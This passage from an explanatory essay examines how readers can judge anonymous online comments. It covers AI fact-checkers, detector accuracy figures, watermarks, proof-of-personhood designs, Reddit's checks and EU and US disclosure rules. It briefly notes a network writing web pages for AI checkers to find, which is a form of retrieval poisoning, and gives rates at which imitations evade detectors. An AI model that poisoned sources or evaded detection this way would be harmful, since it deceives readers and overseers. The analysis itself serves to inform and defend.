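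People can learn to check what they read, but the gains are small so far. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested two habits on 2,666 adults in Germany. The first was checking whether a news outlet is trustworthy, and the second was searching for evidence about the claim itself. Both slightly improved people's ability to tell true from false, although some of the improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. A reader of anonymous comments can use only the second habit, since there is no outlet to look up.

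She could also hand the job to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did this because no human team could have checked nearly half a million claims. They used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, and on a sample its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is close agreement for a model from 2025 and good enough for comparing thousands of conversations, but it still allows plenty of mistakes about single claims. Stafford quotes a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem, and 20% had major problems of accuracy. Current assistants are well ahead of those and probably do better.

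Even an imperfect checker can help a reader find inaccurate claims. Suppose it catches 90% of inaccurate claims and wrongly flags 10% of accurate ones. If seven of 22 claims were inaccurate, it would flag about six of those seven and one or two of the other 15. The reader could check those eight or so herself in 40 minutes, and a sender who relied on errors would then gain little by sending them to her.

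A sender who relied on selecting true facts would gain as much as before, because a checker that takes claims one at a time would pass all five facts about the bus lanes. The reader has to ask the checker a different question, such as what the best evidence is on the other side. The answer will depend on the pages the checker finds, and some senders now write pages for machines to find, as the Pravda network seems to. The checker may also be biased. But the reader knows which assistant she is using and can put the same question to another.

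Testimony is the hardest thing for any checker to verify. A checker can find out whether buses on a route have become faster on average, and a reader who has that figure no longer needs an anonymous commuter's story about his morning. No such figure exists for many other personal stories. Nobody keeps public records of what happened to a particular survivor of abuse, so a reader who gives little weight to unsupported testimony will give little weight to hers, whether or not it is true.

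## Can software, identity checks or disclosure rules reveal the source?

A forum may be able to learn something about the account that posted an anonymous abuse survivor's story, though no checker can look up what happened to her. It could try to establish whether a machine wrote the text, whether the account belongs to a person with no other account there, who that person is, or what the sender wants readers to believe. No single remedy can establish all of this. Detection software and watermarks give evidence of machine authorship, while identity checks give evidence about the person. Most of the new disclosure rules also concern machine authorship, and only a few require a sender to reveal whose interest a message serves.

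### How detection software decides

Some detectors, including Pangram and Originality.ai, are *trained classifiers*. Their developers collect texts by people and texts by language models, and adjust a neural network until it gives the AI texts higher scores. The program flags any text that scores above a threshold. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that the program mistakes for AI writing and train it further on those. They say this pushes false alarms towards zero.

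Statistical methods instead measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the *perplexity* is

(*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

If every word had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as though the writer had chosen each word from four equally likely options. Language models tend to produce probable words, so low perplexity suggests a machine. People who write plain, conventional sentences can also score low, which causes false alarms. GPTZero, another commercial detector, combines perplexity with *burstiness*, which is how much perplexity varies across the text.

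Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested these three programs and a free one, RoBERTa, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They used 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Pangram did best, wrongly flagging less than 1% of the human texts in every genre and missing at most 2% of the AI texts in any combination of genre and model. RoBERTa, whose developers trained it on output from the 2019 model GPT-2, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human texts.

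These figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre after seeing which passages were AI-written, which a forum could not do. Using a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres makes little difference for Pangram, which wrongly flagged none of the human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI ones. It makes a large one for Originality.ai, which missed 37% of the passages by one of the models at that threshold.

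Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested how well the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 detect AI text that imitates a particular author. The Chicago test did not include such imitations. Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. It then had three newer models write some passages on a plain request and others in imitation of a particular author.

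On the plain requests, each detector missed 1% of the AI passages or fewer. On the imitations, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific prose was the hardest to detect, with about a quarter of imitations missed. Pangram missed only 4 of 99 blog posts, which are closer to what appears on a forum. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, and counting it as a success would lower Pangram's overall figure from 10% to 6%.

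Pangram and GPTZero did not wrongly flag any human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4%, including 10% of the fiction. For long texts, a flag from the better detectors is therefore strong evidence that a machine wrote the text, but the lack of a flag is weaker evidence that a person did. This difference will probably be largest for senders who put the most effort into their messages.

### What a flag means on a short post

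Comments on forums are often much shorter than 500 words. Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages of under 50 words, and pooling their published rates across genres and models gives Pangram a hit rate of about 98% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. For GPTZero the rates are about 91% and 2.4%, and for RoBERTa 76% and 38%. (Originality.ai refused to score some of the passages.)

Suppose AI wrote 5% of a forum's short posts. The table applies these rates to 1,000 short posts, 50 written by AI and 950 by people.

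| Detector | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPTZero | 45 | 23 | 66% |
| RoBERTa | 38 | 361 | 10% |

Even with the best detector, about one in five flagged accounts would belong to a real person. That is accurate enough to help decide which comments to read more carefully, but a moderator who banned every flagged account would wrongly ban a dozen people.

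The 81% is uncertain because Pangram's false-alarm rate was measured on only about 160 human passages this short, two or three of which it wrongly flagged as AI-written. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 4%, and the share of flags that are correct anywhere from 55% to 97%. Pangram's chief executive gives a much lower false-alarm rate, one in 10,000, but that figure applies to a survey that left out posts this short.

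Jabarian and Imas suggest that detector users first choose the false-alarm rate they can tolerate, then set the threshold to stay below it. This is sensible because the right rate depends on the consequences of a flag. A forum that only attaches a small "possibly AI" note can tolerate more false alarms than a university that expels students. But the number of human texts limits how strict a cap can be tested. The strictest cap in the paper is one false alarm in 10,000. With 1,992 human texts, a detector can meet that cap only by raising no false alarms, which a detector with a true rate of one in 1,000 would do about one time in seven.

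Even a perfect detector of AI text would leave the reader unsure of the writer's motive. Suppose one commenter in ten is a lobbyist and the rest are neighbours, and that lobbyists draft with AI 60% of the time and neighbours 20% of the time. A flag would then raise the chance that the writer is a lobbyist from 10% to 25%, and the other 75% of flagged writers would be neighbours who wanted help with their writing.

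Cost is not much of an obstacle. The Los Angeles air-quality agency could have run Pangram on the 20,000 comments it received in 2025 to test the claim that AI had not written them. At the prices Jabarian and Imas report, this would have cost between $30 and $450, depending on the length of the comments.

### Watermarks and signed records

A detector has to guess from style, whereas a *watermark* is a pattern that a language model's developer puts into its text for software to find later. A model usually has several good candidates for each word, and a secret key tilts the choice slightly towards some of them. Readers can't see the pattern, but a program with the key can look for it by counting how often the favoured words appear.

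In a simple watermark, the key selects a different half of the vocabulary to favour at each step. By chance, about 50% of the words in ordinary text will be favoured ones. If the share in marked text is 60%, 100 words of it will contain about 60 favoured words, and about one unmarked text in 35 of the same length will have at least 60 by chance. A marked text of 400 words will contain about 240, and fewer than one unmarked text in 20,000 of that length will have as many. Watermarks therefore work much better on articles than on comments.

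Watermarks in real systems are also harder to detect in short passages. OpenAI switched on a watermark for ChatGPT users in the European Union in November 2026. In the company's tests, its detector found the mark in about 95% of passages of 400 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly three paragraphs, but in only about 80% of 200-token passages, according to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*. The EU's code of practice asks AI companies to mark text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, about 150 words, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, so many comments about bus lanes would be too short to need a mark.

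Anthropic has watermarked text from its new Claude models since August and is adding the mark to older ones. Its watermark applies worldwide, while OpenAI's covers only users in the EU. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark as a way to determine the likelihood that Claude was involved in writing a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release could carry an AI signature even if a press officer used Claude only to tidy or translate it. Someone who wrote her own comment, vouches for every word and asked a chatbot only to correct the spelling might get the same mark as a campaign that generated its comments from nothing.

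Ordinary readers often can't check for the mark. For now, OpenAI gives its detector only to researchers and specialist organisations that it approves individually. This seems hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), under which a company must make the means of detection available to the people who may see the content.

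The absence of a watermark is poor evidence that a human wrote a message. An older guide, Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, notes that watermarking needs the cooperation of AI developers, which is harder to secure with open-source models. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta have signed the EU code, but a sender can use another developer's model. If 20% of comments are AI-written and software can detect a watermark in 40% of those, a comment without a detectable watermark still has a 13% chance of being AI-written.

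For images and documents, companies can attach a *provenance record*, a cryptographically signed note of where the file came from and which tools changed it. The main standard is called C2PA. The signature shows whether someone has altered the record, but the whole record can also be lost. OpenAI's *Supporting EU trustworthy AI ecosystem* lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the causes. A forum comment is plain text, with no file to carry a record. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* explains that a record from Claude shows only that the model may have made or processed the file, and does not identify the user or author.

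### Limiting each person to one account

Identity checks verify who or what is behind an account instead of analyzing its text. Requiring people to prove their names would stop most impersonation, but it would also silence people who need anonymity, such as a mechanic who wants to report faulty brakes. *Proof of personhood* is meant to avoid this problem by showing that an account belongs to a real person with no other account on the same site, without revealing who that person is.

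This sounds contradictory, since a forum that doesn't know who its users are would seem unable to tell whether two of them are the same. Cryptography gets around the difficulty. Designs vary, but a simple one works like this, with a post office doing the checking:

1. A resident's phone generates a long random secret, *k*. It then calculates *H*(*k*), where *H* is a *hash function*, a calculation that is easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse.
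2. At the post office, a clerk confirms that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, and adds *H*(*k*) to a public list. The secret itself never leaves her phone.
3. When she joins the bus-lane forum, her phone calculates a tag, *H*(*k*, "bus-lane forum"), and sends it to the site. It also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which is a way of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The statement is that the tag comes from a secret whose hash is somewhere on the public list.
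4. The forum checks the proof and looks for the tag among its existing accounts. If the tag is new, she gets an account. If she tries to open a second one, her phone can only produce the same tag, and the forum refuses.

The forum learns that she is on the list but not which entry is hers. The post office knows her entry but can't calculate her tag, because it never saw *k*. Another site uses a different name in the hash, so her tag there is different and the two sites can't match her accounts by comparing tags.

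Such a system would have stopped the simplest form of false agreement. An operator who wanted ten accounts on the bus-lane forum would have needed ten people. The University of Zurich's 34 accounts would have required the help of 34 staff or family members. The system would also make bans last, since a banned user could not return under a new name.

A check that each account belongs to a unique human would not stop a lobbyist with one account, because he would pass it. His praise of the lanes would still have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and he could still have a chatbot write it. If a campaign sends ten real residents the same argument, they would also pass, but their opinions would not be independent and the reader would still overcount them.

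People can also rent out their credentials. If residents did this for $20 each, ten voices in a thread would cost $200, which a company that builds bus lanes could easily afford, while 20,000 letters to an agency would cost $400,000. So the check is more useful against floods of messages than against a small deception in a small forum. Lasting bans should raise the price somewhat, since someone who rents out her only credential risks losing her own access. A forum could ask for fresh proof from time to time, but someone who has agreed to lend her phone could supply it, as could someone who shares her account with three others in her household.

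The privacy problem lies mainly in the second step. To prevent anyone from enrolling twice, the issuer has to keep something that identifies each person, such as a passport number or a code made from a scan of the eye. Theft of eye codes can do more lasting harm than theft of passwords, because people can change their passwords but not their eyes. The issuer also decides who counts as a person, and may turn away people without papers or a suitable phone. If several issuers serve the same forum without comparing their records, one person can enrol with each and get several accounts. Comparing the records would fix this, but would create a larger shared database.

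The zero-knowledge proof hides the mechanic's name from the forum, but her internet address and the details in her post may still give her away. She also won't use the system unless she believes it works as described. Few people can check such a proof themselves, so a system that protected her might still deter her almost as much as one that didn't.

### What Reddit checks

Reddit announced a much lighter check in March 2026. It asks for proof that a human is behind an account only when the account looks "fishy", for example by writing or posting unusually fast, and it may restrict accounts that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that most users will never see a prompt. So far, users can verify with Face ID or passkeys, which are digital keys that a phone or computer releases after a touch or a glance, and Reddit does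 not receive their names.

These methods show that somebody is holding the device. In TechRadar's *Reddit has some ideas about how to solve its bot problem*, the company's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says such a check "just proves that there's a person there". It doesn't limit that person to one account, so any one of the Zurich researchers could have touched a sensor for all 34 accounts. Reddit is also considering World ID, a scheme that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded and that scans people's eyes to keep them from enrolling twice. That would come closer to the post-office design, but it would also raise privacy objections.

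Since the end of March, Reddit has also put an "[App]" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts so that users know whether they are talking to a person, as Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains. The label works for openly automated accounts. But Reddit's general rules allow people to write posts and comments with AI, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, although moderators can forbid it in their own forums. A user who has passed the check can therefore paste in a chatbot's answer without breaking a site-wide rule or receiving a label.

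Reddit also offers verified profiles to brands and publishers. These show the organisation's name, from which readers can infer a good deal about its motives, but only organisations that want to be identified will apply.

Some identity checks could confirm a fact about a person without revealing their name. For instance, a digital wallet might prove that its owner lives in New Mexico. If an agency had asked for such proof, it could have sorted the comments on Project Jupiter by residence without making residents publish their names.

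### When reviewers have to be customers

None of these schemes has run long enough on a large discussion forum to show how it affects hidden persuasion. Hotel reviews offer an older natural comparison. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared two American travel sites. Anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months.

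They looked for signs of faking across groups of hotels, rather than for individual fakes, by comparing how reviews differed between TripAdvisor and Expedia for different kinds of hotel. They needed to compare both sites and hotels because the two sites may attract different travellers and some hotels are better than others. An independent hotel with a small owner has more to gain from faking than a branch of a large chain, where a scandal would damage many hotels. If faking is common on TripAdvisor, the open site, independent hotels should have more five-star reviews there than on Expedia, by a wider margin than chain hotels do. If hotels also attack their rivals, the neighbours of independent hotels should have more one-star and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor.

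Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 reviews there, 37 of them with five stars, so seven fakes would be 6% of all its reviews and 19% of its five-star reviews. They also estimate that a hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 30 negative reviews in total.

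These estimates are differences between types of hotel, so the true numbers are higher if chains also post fake reviews or if some fake reviews get onto Expedia. The estimates also assume that users of both sites have the same tastes in hotels. If TripAdvisor's users like small independents more than Expedia's users do, that could produce extra five-star reviews without any fraud, but it would not so easily explain the extra bad reviews of neighboring hotels.

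Expedia's rule showed that the reviewer had paid for a stay, which is different from proof of personhood but is some support for her testimony about the room. It also made faking a review more expensive and risky. A hotel that books its own rooms gets much of the money back, so the greater deterrent may have been the credit card, which identified the reviewer to Expedia even though readers saw no name.

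Language models have made fake reviews much easier to write since 2014, but reviewers must still pay for a hotel booking under a rule like Expedia's, so that rule should have remained more effective than any method that depends on the text. An equivalent is hard to find for public debate. A bus company could let people prove with a travel card that they had used the new lanes, which would lend some weight to a stranger's report of a quicker journey. But this would exclude the shopkeeper who lost her parking spaces, unless the forum found another way to verify her. People giving opinions about taxes or the death penalty have no comparable purchase to verify.

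### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure. The law distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, from *deployers*, who use them for professional purposes. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page gives providers two duties. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this period has ended.

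Deployers must label deepfakes, which under the Act include images and audio as well as video. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Breaking any of these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

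The table shows how the rules apply to messages about bus lanes, based on the European Commission's guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and courts could interpret the law differently.

| Sender | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| An AI agent that runs a forum account and replies to people | Its provider must design it to identify itself as an AI |
| A lobbying firm that publishes AI-written articles nobody has checked | The firm must label them |
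| The same firm, after an expert has checked the facts and the firm has taken editorial responsibility | No visible label |
| A bus-lane builder that hires the firm and leaves the use of AI to it | None |
| A resident who posts an AI-written comment in a private capacity | None |
| The forum that hosts the comments | None, if it only hosts them |

The builder's exemption is the troublesome one for readers, because the builder's interest is what they would want to take into account when judging the articles. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. A label on the firm's articles would mark them as AI-generated but would not name the builder.

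One passage in the guidelines states that AI agents should disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". If providers followed this literally, an automated commenter would have to name its client, which is much more useful to a reader than the word "AI". Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider might dispute having to name the client.

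The other passage requires human reviewers to know the subject and check the facts, so a quick glance or a spelling check is not enough. Whoever takes editorial responsibility should also publish their identity and contact details somewhere easy to find. A campaign can then avoid the AI label only by naming who is responsible for the text. Readers would probably benefit from having a name instead of a label, because labels change persuasion little and the sender's aim can matter a lot. But the name may belong to a front group, and the guidelines don't require it to appear beside each message.

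### Who can ignore the duty?

Private individuals are the largest exempt group. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the exemption covers even someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media. It no longer applies if the person regularly earns money from the activity or acts for a professional deployer. A paid campaigner and an enthusiastic resident look alike on a forum, so an outsider can't tell from an unlabelled comment whether anybody has broken the law.

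A message can also fall outside the rule on interactive systems if a person reviews and sends it. The rule applies when an AI agent replies to a forum user, but if a campaign worker reads the agent's reply, approves it and sends it as the main correspondent, the guidelines treat the conversation as one between people. Under the guidelines, the mere possibility of human review isn't enough. Private letters also fall outside the rule on published text, so that rule might not cover a mass mailing to officials unless the agency puts the letters online.

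The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Under the guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation need not reveal the AI. A European team that built a system for an experiment like the one on r/changemyview could well claim this exemption, although research ethics and data-protection law would still apply.

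Other senders have a duty to disclose but ignore it. The EU rules cover deployers outside the EU if they direct AI content at people inside it, but a fine would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. To prove a breach, an authority has to show that AI wrote the text and that no qualified person reviewed it. Detection software can help with the first point, but proving the second depends on the sender's own records.

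American state laws are narrower. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot is enough to comply. Unlike Article 50, the law makes the duty depend on the bot's purpose, so it doesn't cover a bot used to argue about a council's bus budget, which involves neither a sale nor a vote in an election. California's 2026 bill on public comments deals with impersonation, and neither measure requires a campaign to disclose who paid for it.

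### Do unlabelled messages look more trustworthy?

If honest senders label their AI text and dishonest ones don't, labels can mislead people about unlabelled text. Suppose people wrote 80 of 100 comments, well-meaning organisations generated 10 with AI, and a covert campaign generated the other 10. Before a labelling rule, the campaign accounts for 10% of unlabelled comments. Once the organisations comply with the rule, it accounts for 10 of the remaining 90, or 11%. The unlabelled comments are now very slightly less reliable, but a reader who trusts the labels will think people wrote them all.

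Her mistake makes her too confident. If she assumes that an unlabelled report of a quicker journey comes from a neighbour, she gives it a likelihood ratio of 4 and becomes 80% confident that the lanes work. If the campaign always invents such reports, the correct ratio for an unlabelled one is about 2.6, and she should be 72% or 73% confident.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake the *implied truth effect*. In the experiments behind the name, fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made others without a warning seem more accurate. The effect may not be as strong for AI labels, since labeling a story as AI-written differs from warning that it is false.

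The effect may be smaller for AI labels, or perhaps even reversed. Zhu and Molnar's participants seem to have assumed a human writer unless somebody mentioned AI, so a missing label can't make such readers much more confident that a person wrote the message. Regularly seeing labels on other messages might even remind them that AI is common and make them more suspicious of unlabelled ones. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how complete readers believe the labelling to be. A forum that claimed to label all AI content would encourage readers to assume that unlabelled comments were human-written, while one that said it labelled only accounts registered as automated would give them a better idea of what an unlabelled comment might be.

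### Rules that require the motive

Older advertising rules deal more directly with what a reader wants to know. Under US Federal Trade Commission guidelines, which Mayzlin and colleagues describe, people who endorse a product online must disclose any material connection with its maker. The guidelines give the example of a music player company's employee who praises its products on a message board for enthusiasts. The employee should disclose the job because knowing about it would change how much weight other users gave the praise. That reason applies whether the employee or a chatbot wrote the post.

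The same rule applied to public debate would require the bus-lane lobbyist to name his client. It would have to exempt the neighbour who cares about buses and gets nothing for saying so, so somebody would have to decide which connections matter. A free travel pass is probably too small to count and a job with the builder clearly counts, but many cases would fall in between. The rule would also force some people to choose between staying silent and being identified. The mechanic has a material connection with the bus company, and in a small town, naming her employer might be enough to identify her.

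Disclosure rules would be easiest to enforce where someone controls which messages are accepted. An agency can refuse to count letters from a mass campaign until its organiser names the funder, and it can ask for payment records if the answer looks false. A forum has no such records to demand. A lobbyist who posts a single well-written comment from a verified account, in his own words and without mentioning a client, would pass every check the forum could run.
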